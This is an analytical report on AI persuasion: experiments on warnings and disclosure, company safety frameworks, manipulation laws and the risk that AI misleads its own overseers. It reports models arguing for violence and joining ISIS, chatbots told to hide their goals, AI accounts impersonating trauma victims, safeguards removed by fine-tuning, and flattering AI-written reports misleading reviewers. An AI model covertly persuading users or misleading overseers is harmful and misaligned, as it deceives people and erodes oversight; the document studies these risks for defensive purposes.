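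### Can people learn to be sceptical?

A short warning can make people much harder to persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Warning participants that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively cut persuasion by 48 per cent. Also telling them which side the model would argue for made no detectable further difference.

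In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found a similar reduction among 1,500 UK adults. Without any disclosure, a campaign's chatbot moved people by 12.6 points. A label saying its messages were AI-generated didn't reduce this effect, probably because 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group already knew that. When participants could read the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal, they moved by only 6.3 points.

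Those participants also reported arguing back more, which may be part of the reason. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which every participant talked to an AI, but some believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and were persuaded more. They thought its opinion was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing. Familiarity with AI might therefore make people easier to persuade unless they also learn to argue back. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite another study in which it made no difference whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a person.

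The warnings worked within minutes, but a long gap helps only if people stay sceptical for years. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) found that participants became less likely to go along with a deceptive AI as they worked through a series of questions, while a truthful one kept its influence. This is encouraging because a society would need that kind of learning, though it happened within one experiment. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think their disclosure might lose its effect as people get used to seeing it.

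Warnings also don't work everywhere. Disclosure made little difference in the ebook experiment, perhaps because readers lose almost nothing by choosing a sponsored book. A dishonest persuader won't give a warning. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes a covert study in which researchers in Zurich let AI accounts argue on a Reddit forum. The accounts, some of which pretended to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, changed more minds than about 98 per cent of the forum's human users. People go to that forum to have their opinions challenged, so the result may not apply elsewhere.

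Scepticism can also lead people to reject accurate information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some participants that ChatGPT was biased towards the party they opposed. This made it 28 per cent less effective at correcting their mistaken beliefs. A politician who disliked what a chatbot said could make the same accusation, whether or not it was true. The warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, however, did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

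### Do rival persuaders cancel out?

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that decisions about laws, investment and donations usually involve competing persuaders, whose influence may partly cancel out. The formula's assumption that opponents cancel half of the shift means the weaker side has half as much total influence as the stronger one.

Real contests may be less even. Chen and colleagues found clear differences in persuasiveness between companies' models, and one side may spend far more than the other. Tadepalli reports that Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of the spending on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. If influence were proportional to spending, the Democrats' advertisements would have offset only a ninth of the influence of the Republicans'. Yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Many things affect an election, so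 this doesn't show that the advertisements failed, but it suggests that spending is a poor guide to influence.

Opposing chatbots could cancel out exactly in their effect on average opinion and still move the two sides apart, if each side's chatbots reached only its own supporters. The election experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because chatbots that agreed with voters had little effect on them. Such chatbots may be better at stopping people from changing their minds than at making them more extreme.

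People could also talk to the other side's chatbot. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants who did this before a discussion with other people changed their opinions more than those who talked to other kinds of chatbot. But *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which analysed conversations with 336 people, suggests that those with extreme views may become more entrenched when a chatbot disagrees with them. Improvements may also fade. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports that people who defended their opinion against an AI softened it and viewed their opponents more favourably, but their hostility returned between sessions.

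Opposing efforts at persuasion could also cancel out without bringing people closer to the truth. Kokotajlo considered whether the side that was right would win more often if everybody had software for making arguments. He thought this unlikely, because the internet hadn't had that effect. The experiments with debaters give little reason to disagree, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

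*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that competition can do more than cancel influence. In the model, a ruling elite needs majority support for its policy and can pay to change public opinion. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to the elite, and that moving a share *x* of the public costs 100*x*². The elite would then pay to move at most 10 per cent of people, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. If 65 per cent of the public oppose the policy, the elite would not pay to overturn that majority, because it would need to move 15 per cent. If AI cuts the cost to 25*x*², the elite can afford to move 20 per cent, which is enough to overturn it.

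A single elite that doesn't know which policy it will want next has a reason to keep the public evenly divided, because a small push can then produce a majority either way. When two opposed elites take turns in power, an evenly divided public is also easy for the rival to win over. Each elite may therefore try to push opinion so far that the other would find it too hard to reverse. Competition could then make the public agree more, but on whatever policy the last winner wanted.

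This depends on public opinion staying where the elite moves it. If most of the change fades within months, as it did in the experiments, the elite would have to keep paying to maintain either a divided public or a secure majority. Cheaper AI would lower that cost, so the model is more worrying if the gap is long.

### Practising on weaker systems

A long gap would let people learn from their mistakes while persuasive AI was still fairly weak. This would help most if the technology improved gradually. Persuasiveness has risen slowly with model size, so a defence that halved the effect of today's models might stay useful for years. Researchers have already learned that labelling a chatbot as AI does little and that revealing its purpose does much more. They would have had no time to learn this if persuasive and transformative AI had arrived in the same month.

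But these lessons may not carry over. People learned from Grok's outbursts to look for obvious bias, and quiet persuasion is much harder to notice. Users of the covert assistant rated it only 0.12 standard deviations more biased than an ordinary one, compared with 1.28 for the chatbot that argued openly. Years of clumsy propaganda could also convince people that AI persuasion is harmless just before it becomes more effective.

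Barnes thought there was probably a point of no return, after which the people controlling persuasive systems could take over any effort to make AI truthful. But if most people had already adopted reliably truthful assistants, those assistants could filter out manipulation. The benefit of a long gap would then depend on whether truthful or manipulative assistants spread first.

Truthful assistants are at a disadvantage in that race because they are harder to train. A developer can find out whether an answer was persuasive by asking the person who read it, but may need an expert to check whether it was correct. If companies spent the gap mostly training their models on customers' approval, it would be poor practice for resisting manipulation.

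### If automation comes first

If automation came first, AI would do most paid work while persuading no better than a competent person. It could still talk to everyone at very little cost, and the owners of automated businesses would have plenty of money to spend on persuasion. People would have time to build defences, but many would be losing their incomes while they did so.

One worry is that people who lost their jobs would become isolated, spend more time with chatbots and become easier to influence. Each step is plausible, but there is little evidence that one would lead to the next. Many people get much of their daily company at work, though unemployment might be less isolating if most of their neighbours were unemployed too. The Gallup survey found that young people who use AI companions are lonelier than those who don't, but it couldn't show whether the loneliness or the companion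 use came first.

The evidence for the last step is also weak. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who had trusted the assistant beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The large persuasion trials weren't designed to test whether losing a job makes someone easier to persuade.

Mass unemployment might affect reach more than it affected loneliness. Velez and colleagues' assistant had trouble finding an opening to discuss basic income, because only 1.8 per cent of conversations were about economic problems and 4.5 per cent were about everyday money and work. If millions of people had lost their jobs to AI, they would presumably bring up these subjects far more often. AI companies would also have a stake in what the public thought about taxes, benefits and regulation.

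On the other hand, people whose income depended on a policy would probably think harder about it and hold stronger views. In the same experiment, the open conversation had, if anything, a smaller effect on people with stronger views. If reach tripled and the effect on each person halved, the total shift in opinion would still be 50 per cent larger, but nobody knows how much either would change.

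## What a long gap would mean for oversight

If persuasive AI comes first by several years, the people who oversee AI will be talking to it during those years, like everyone else. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues more generally that what people prepare for should depend on the order of AI's effects. Early changes affect who has power, how people think about AI and what tools they have, which affects how well they handle later changes.

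### Preparing for whatever comes first

Forethought describes three possible trajectories. The first is a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets it improve very rapidly, so superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's. The most useful preparation would be planning to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown. The second is a "turbocharged economy", in which AI agents take on longer and longer tasks and speed up growth. People would learn by trial and error how to manage these agents, but many would lose their jobs. Legal rules for agents and ways to keep power from becoming too concentrated would help. The third is "epistemics first", in which AI starts by changing how people find information, make decisions and coordinate.

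If persuasive AI arrived long before economically transformative AI, the result would most resemble Forethought's "epistemics first" scenario, although Forethought's version is more hopeful. It imagines decision-makers who understand their situation far better than anyone can today, but warns that AI assistants could instead mislead many people. An assistant that people consult about everything could either improve their understanding or mislead them.

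Forethought also argues that people can influence the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Funders and developers could speed up tools for coordination or safety research so that society has them before superintelligence. Speeding up these tools seems more realistic than holding back persuasion, which seems to improve along with models' general conversational ability. A government that wanted a better order would probably do more good by getting truthful assistants into use early than by trying to delay persuasive ones.

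Many people who work on AI risk prepare only for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought thinks this makes most sense for someone who believes that AGI will arrive too fast for earlier systems to change much, or that their work would make the most difference if it did. Forethought doubts both beliefs. Current AI already seems close to what some large changes would require, and technology rarely advances in one great jump. If AGI did arrive that fast, safety researchers would have little competition for attention, but Forethought suspects they often wouldn't be well placed to help.

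The obvious reply is that effort is limited and belongs on the largest risk. But even on Barnes's estimate that persuasion is about a tenth as great a threat as standard alignment failure, it doesn't follow that persuasion should get nothing. Suppose the value of work on each problem is the size of the threat multiplied by the logarithm of the effort spent, so that returns diminish. If alignment gets a share *x* of the effort, the best split maximises

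10 ln(*x*) + ln(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 10/11.

Persuasion would then get about 9 per cent. The formula is only illustrative, and the right share would be smaller if early work on persuasion achieved little.

Forethought adds that only people today can work on the earliest problems, while later researchers, possibly with a great deal of automated help, can work on later ones. This argument holds if there is time between the early changes and the later ones. In a silent explosion there would be almost no time between them, so the case for working on persuasion now depends partly on how likely a long gap is.

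### Persuasion in company safety frameworks

AI companies use safety frameworks to set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risks in its first framework, in December 2023, but dropped it from the second, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under the new rules, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm counts as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

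OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit these criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. Persuasion also fits the last criterion poorly, since most of the opinion change in experiments fades within months. Influence campaigns aren't new either, though the criteria allow for a harm that is new in its scale or cost. Criteria like these suit a pathogen or a cyberattack, but they tend to exclude an ability that does its damage gradually. A long gap would give persuasive AI years to do that kind of damage.

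In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would still address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, and mentioned its work on standards for tracing where content comes from. OpenAI has a point, because testing a model before release can't reveal who will later use it to run fake accounts. But tracing content does little for someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot.

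Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. Mowshowitz objected more strongly in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, because OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category". That label is for dangers that don't yet meet the criteria but need more study, which seems to describe persuasion. Other categories still cover parts of persuasion. Long-range autonomy includes tricking people into giving an AI access, and undermining safeguards includes deception.

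Persuasion returned in May 2026 in a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. The document lists "harmful manipulation" beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It defines three tiers of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise its main framework, but its stated reasons were hacking and alignment.

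Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A representative told Axios that Google DeepMind had developed new tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The current version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the level "exploratory". It also has a lower level for weapons that brings in precautions earlier, but no such lower level for manipulation.

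Google DeepMind recommends only moderately strict security for a model that reaches the manipulation level, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That is sensible if there is a long gap between persuasive and economically transformative AI, but society might not have time to build those defences if both arrived in the same year.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for persuasion. It leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. In an account of the policy's third version, Anthropic says it meets legal requirements through separate documents. Of these three companies, only Google DeepMind has a persuasion threshold in its main framework.

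### What a persuasion threshold would have to measure

Google DeepMind sets its threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", making severe harm more likely. Testing for this means deciding which contexts count, how large a change is substantial and how long the change must last. The framework gives no numbers for any of these.

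The size of the audience matters as much as the size of the effect. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and persuades an extra 1 per cent of them to make a bad investment that loses $1,000:

100,000,000 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $1 billion.

That equals the financial threshold in OpenAI's legal framework, though the losses might not count as the "single incident" it requires. For the losses to total $200 billion, which would meet the Preparedness Framework's level of harm, each of those people would have to lose $200,000.

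Detecting small effects also requires very large experiments. If 1 per cent of people would make the bad investment anyway and the chatbot raised this to 1.1 per cent, an experiment would need about 163,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be more than twice the size of the largest persuasion experiment so far. Across 100 million users, the same effect would mean 100,000 extra bad investments. A threshold based only on experiments could therefore miss harm that is large in total, which supports OpenAI's case for monitoring products after release.

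Monitoring can show a company that a user asked about an investment, but not what the user would have done without the chatbot. The best arrangement would combine experiments to estimate how persuasive a model is with monitoring to show how often it tries to persuade people about money, health or politics. If the company randomly gave some users a less persuasive version, it could also measure the effect of persuasiveness in ordinary use, although some users would have good reason to object to the experiment.

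Google DeepMind (2026) separates efficacy (whether an attempt at manipulation works) from propensity (how often a model makes such an attempt). Its experiments also include a non-AI source of information. That comparison is important for setting a threshold, because a model that is no more harmful than non-AI sources such as leaflets needs no special precautions.

### Will a model try?

In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured only propensity, meaning whether a model tries to persuade. Their test, from the research organisation FAR.AI, asks a model to persuade a simulated user on one of 600 topics, which range from whether cake is better than pie to conspiracy theories and kidnapping people for ransom. Another model plays the user, and a third judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. Because no human hears the arguments,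 researchers can test topics that an ethics board would never allow in an experiment on people.

Every model argued for the harmless claims, and many also argued for the harmful ones. GPT-4o-mini tried to convince the simulated user to use a wrench to attack strangers in a crowd, and Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, attempted persuasion in about 30 per cent of cases on the worst topics. GPT-4o refused between 10 and 40 per cent of clearly harmful requests, but almost none after the researchers trained it on harmful examples to remove its safeguards.

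A 30 per cent attempt rate offers little protection against a persistent user. If refusals were independent, a user who asked five times would get at least one attempt 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). In practice the figure would be lower, because a model that refuses a topic once will often refuse it again.

The results show what these models were willing to write, not whether their arguments would have persuaded anyone. Most people would dismiss an argument for attacking strangers, but Kowal and colleagues reasonably reply that even a very low success rate would be serious on such topics. Their results are also from 2025, and Google quickly improved its model after they reported the problem. A later version of Gemini 2.5 was less willing to persuade on extreme topics by more than 50 percentage points, which suggests that companies can fix this fairly easily when someone measures it.

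A test of obviously harmful topics would miss the influence that seems most likely during a long gap. The covert assistant in the eight-week experiment argued about basic income, and a chatbot that recommends its sponsor's books isn't promoting anything harmful either. The problem in both cases is that the chatbot hides its purpose. A better test would give a model a secret goal on a harmless subject and record whether it pursued the goal and whether it admitted this when asked.

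### Laws on manipulation and companions

In December 2026 the European Union has the broadest rules on manipulation, and some American states have narrower ones on companion chatbots.

| Rule | What it requires | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (applies since February 2025) | Nobody may sell or use AI that distorts people's behaviour through manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting certain vulnerabilities, if significant harm is likely | No fine for manipulation seems to have been announced |
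| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | Companies that sign the safety chapter assess and reduce serious risks from their most advanced models, including harmful manipulation | Companies now list the risk, but OpenAI has no tiers for it |
| New York's law on AI companions (since November 2025) | The companion reminds users that it isn't human, at the start and every three hours, and the operator has a procedure for suicidal users | No published evaluation found |
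| California's SB 243 (since January 2026) | Operators disclose that the companion is AI if users could be misled, prompt known minors to take a break every three hours, and have a procedure for suicidal users | Operators' first annual reports are due in July 2027 |

The EU ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but its conditions are hard to meet. The ebook chatbot would probably be legal, because its users lost almost nothing by taking its advice. A companion that makes people feel guilty about logging off might also be legal, unless the extra time added up to significant harm. The law lists age, disability and a person's social or economic situation as vulnerabilities, so a lawyer for the bereaved man with the insurance chatbot would have to argue that grief belongs on that list, or that the chatbot's technique was deceptive.

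OpenAI tells customers that it has technical safeguards against the practices Article 5 prohibits, but a company's own assurance is weak evidence of compliance. The absence of fines is also weak evidence, because it could mean that the ban deters manipulation, that regulators have not looked, or that they can't prove a chatbot changed somebody's decision.

The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so a small company could build a very persuasive companion on an open model without the chapter applying to it. The code is also voluntary, although companies that don't sign still have to meet the AI Act's requirements in some other way. The code's clearest effect so far has been on paperwork. A sample framework from METR (2025) has the same four main risks as OpenAI's legal framework, including harmful manipulation,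 which suggests that the code has led some companies to restore manipulation to their lists of risks when they might otherwise have left it out.

The American laws respond mainly to suicides and to confusion about whether a companion is human. Neither has much to do with persuasion, and labelling a chatbot as AI did not make it less persuasive in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The three-hour reminder would miss most users. People in the month-long MIT trial talked to ChatGPT for around five minutes a day, so they would never have seen a second reminder. The reminders might help the few who talk all night, who are also most at risk.

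China's internet regulator went further in draft rules published in December 2025. The draft barred providers from designing products to replace human company or make users emotionally dependent, and required them to step in when users showed signs of addiction. These provisions come much closer to regulating AI's ability to persuade. But they would require companies to monitor users' emotions closely, which would also let companies identify when users are lonely and therefore easiest to influence.

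### Overseers who can be persuaded

Oversight depends on people who read what a model writes, so AI can persuade the same people who are supposed to judge it. For example, an evaluator asks a model why it failed a test, a manager reads an AI-written summary before approving a release, and an official uses a chatbot to prepare for a meeting on chatbot regulation.

The model can mislead reviewers without planning to. If its developer trained it on people's approval, it may have learned to write reports that reviewers like, which tend to be clear and confident and to contain good news. Epoch AI's staff caught GPT-6 Astra's mistaken "key finding" because they knew what a good experiment looked like and took the time to check.

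In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, the AI's lead was largest among people who initially disagreed with it, so scepticism doesn't necessarily protect a reviewer from being persuaded. But the participants were members of the public discussing policies they had little reason to study. A specialist judging evidence in her own field, with her reputation at stake, should be harder to persuade, though nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests this.

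Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could give safety reviewers the same test results with either a plain table or an AI-written explanation, and plant a serious flaw in half the cases. If reviewers who read the explanation approved more of the flawed models than those who saw the table, companies would know to keep such explanations out of the decision.

The order of arrival affects how serious this problem is. While people still do most of the work, evaluators can run their own tests and read the raw results instead of relying on the model's account. Once AI does most of the work, they may have little besides that account. Anthropic expects this difficulty when AI can automate research, because AI systems might then produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment while also being good at "deception, manipulation and obfuscation of evidence". It therefore recommends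 treating key evidence as suspect. A long gap would give people years to practise overseeing persuasive AI while they could still check its work themselves.

Officials are probably less protected from AI persuasion than evaluators are. They rarely see raw results and often have to decide quickly on subjects they don't know well. The EU code's description of harmful manipulation includes targeting people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's description focuses on influence operations, elections and public opinion, which leaves out cases where an AI needs to persuade only a few people.

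Rules people set in advance can help, because nobody can talk them out of a decision they have already made. OpenAI now uses such a rule for its riskiest training and tests. If its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule only works if staff check the logs themselves instead of asking the model what happened.

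### What the remedies cost

People traditionally guard against a persuasive adviser by getting a second opinion. Anthropic plans to have at least one expert and disinterested outside party review its risk reports on highly capable models. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group "may opt to" get independent opinions, and the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations.

The value of a second opinion depends on how independent it is. Suppose each of two reviewers has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve it 4 per cent of the time. But if they read the same AI-written summary, and half of each reviewer's mistakes happen because the summary misled them both, then both will approve it about 11 per cent of the time. Giving the second reviewer the raw data instead of the summary would remove the shared cause,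 but the review would take longer, and the company would have to trust an outsider with its secrets.

Disclosure is a cheaper form of oversight, and it works best when it reveals what a chatbot is designed to achieve. A company could publish the instructions behind any chatbot that sells, campaigns or gives advice. Businesses would complain that competitors could copy their instructions, and the instructions wouldn't reveal a bias from training. Constant warnings might also make people distrust accurate information.

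Limits on training models for approval would deal with the cause of much flattery. OpenAI's behaviour rules, which it revised in late 2026, are a step in this direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the rules warn against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". Under the rules, the model should consider what the user might think after reflection, but should not replace the user's judgement with its own prediction of what the user would decide. These rules state what OpenAI wants, and it could keep publishing them while training on thumbs-up ratings.

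A complete ban on approval data would be a mistake, since users' ratings also show when a model is rude, confusing or wrong. A more promising limit would give less weight to immediate ratings and more to later ones, such as whether someone still thought a week afterwards that the advice had helped. If only one user in ten answered the later question, the developer would need ten times as many conversations to collect the same number of ratings. Later ratings might also still reward flattery, because people who took bad advice don't always find out within a week.

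Reporting emotional reliance would help outsiders see whether attachment is growing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) published test results on it, following work with more than 170 mental-health experts that reduced unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. Since OpenAI chose the tests and the standard, nobody can compare its results with another company's. Voluntary reporting also puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because a company that admits that 0.15 per cent of its users seem unhealthily attached looks worse than one that never counted. A legal duty to report, with a common definition, would fix both problems, but companies would have to scan very private conversations. They could limit the intrusion by classifying a small random sample and publishing only totals. At a rate of 0.15 per cent, a sample of 1 million users would still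 include about 1,500 who seem unhealthily attached.

Common reporting and properly independent reviews seem the most urgent of these measures, because they would be useful whichever capability came first. Rules on approval training need more research into what could replace that training. The easiest step would be for safety teams to record which decisions they made after reading an AI's account of its own behaviour, so that they could later check whether those decisions were worse than their others.
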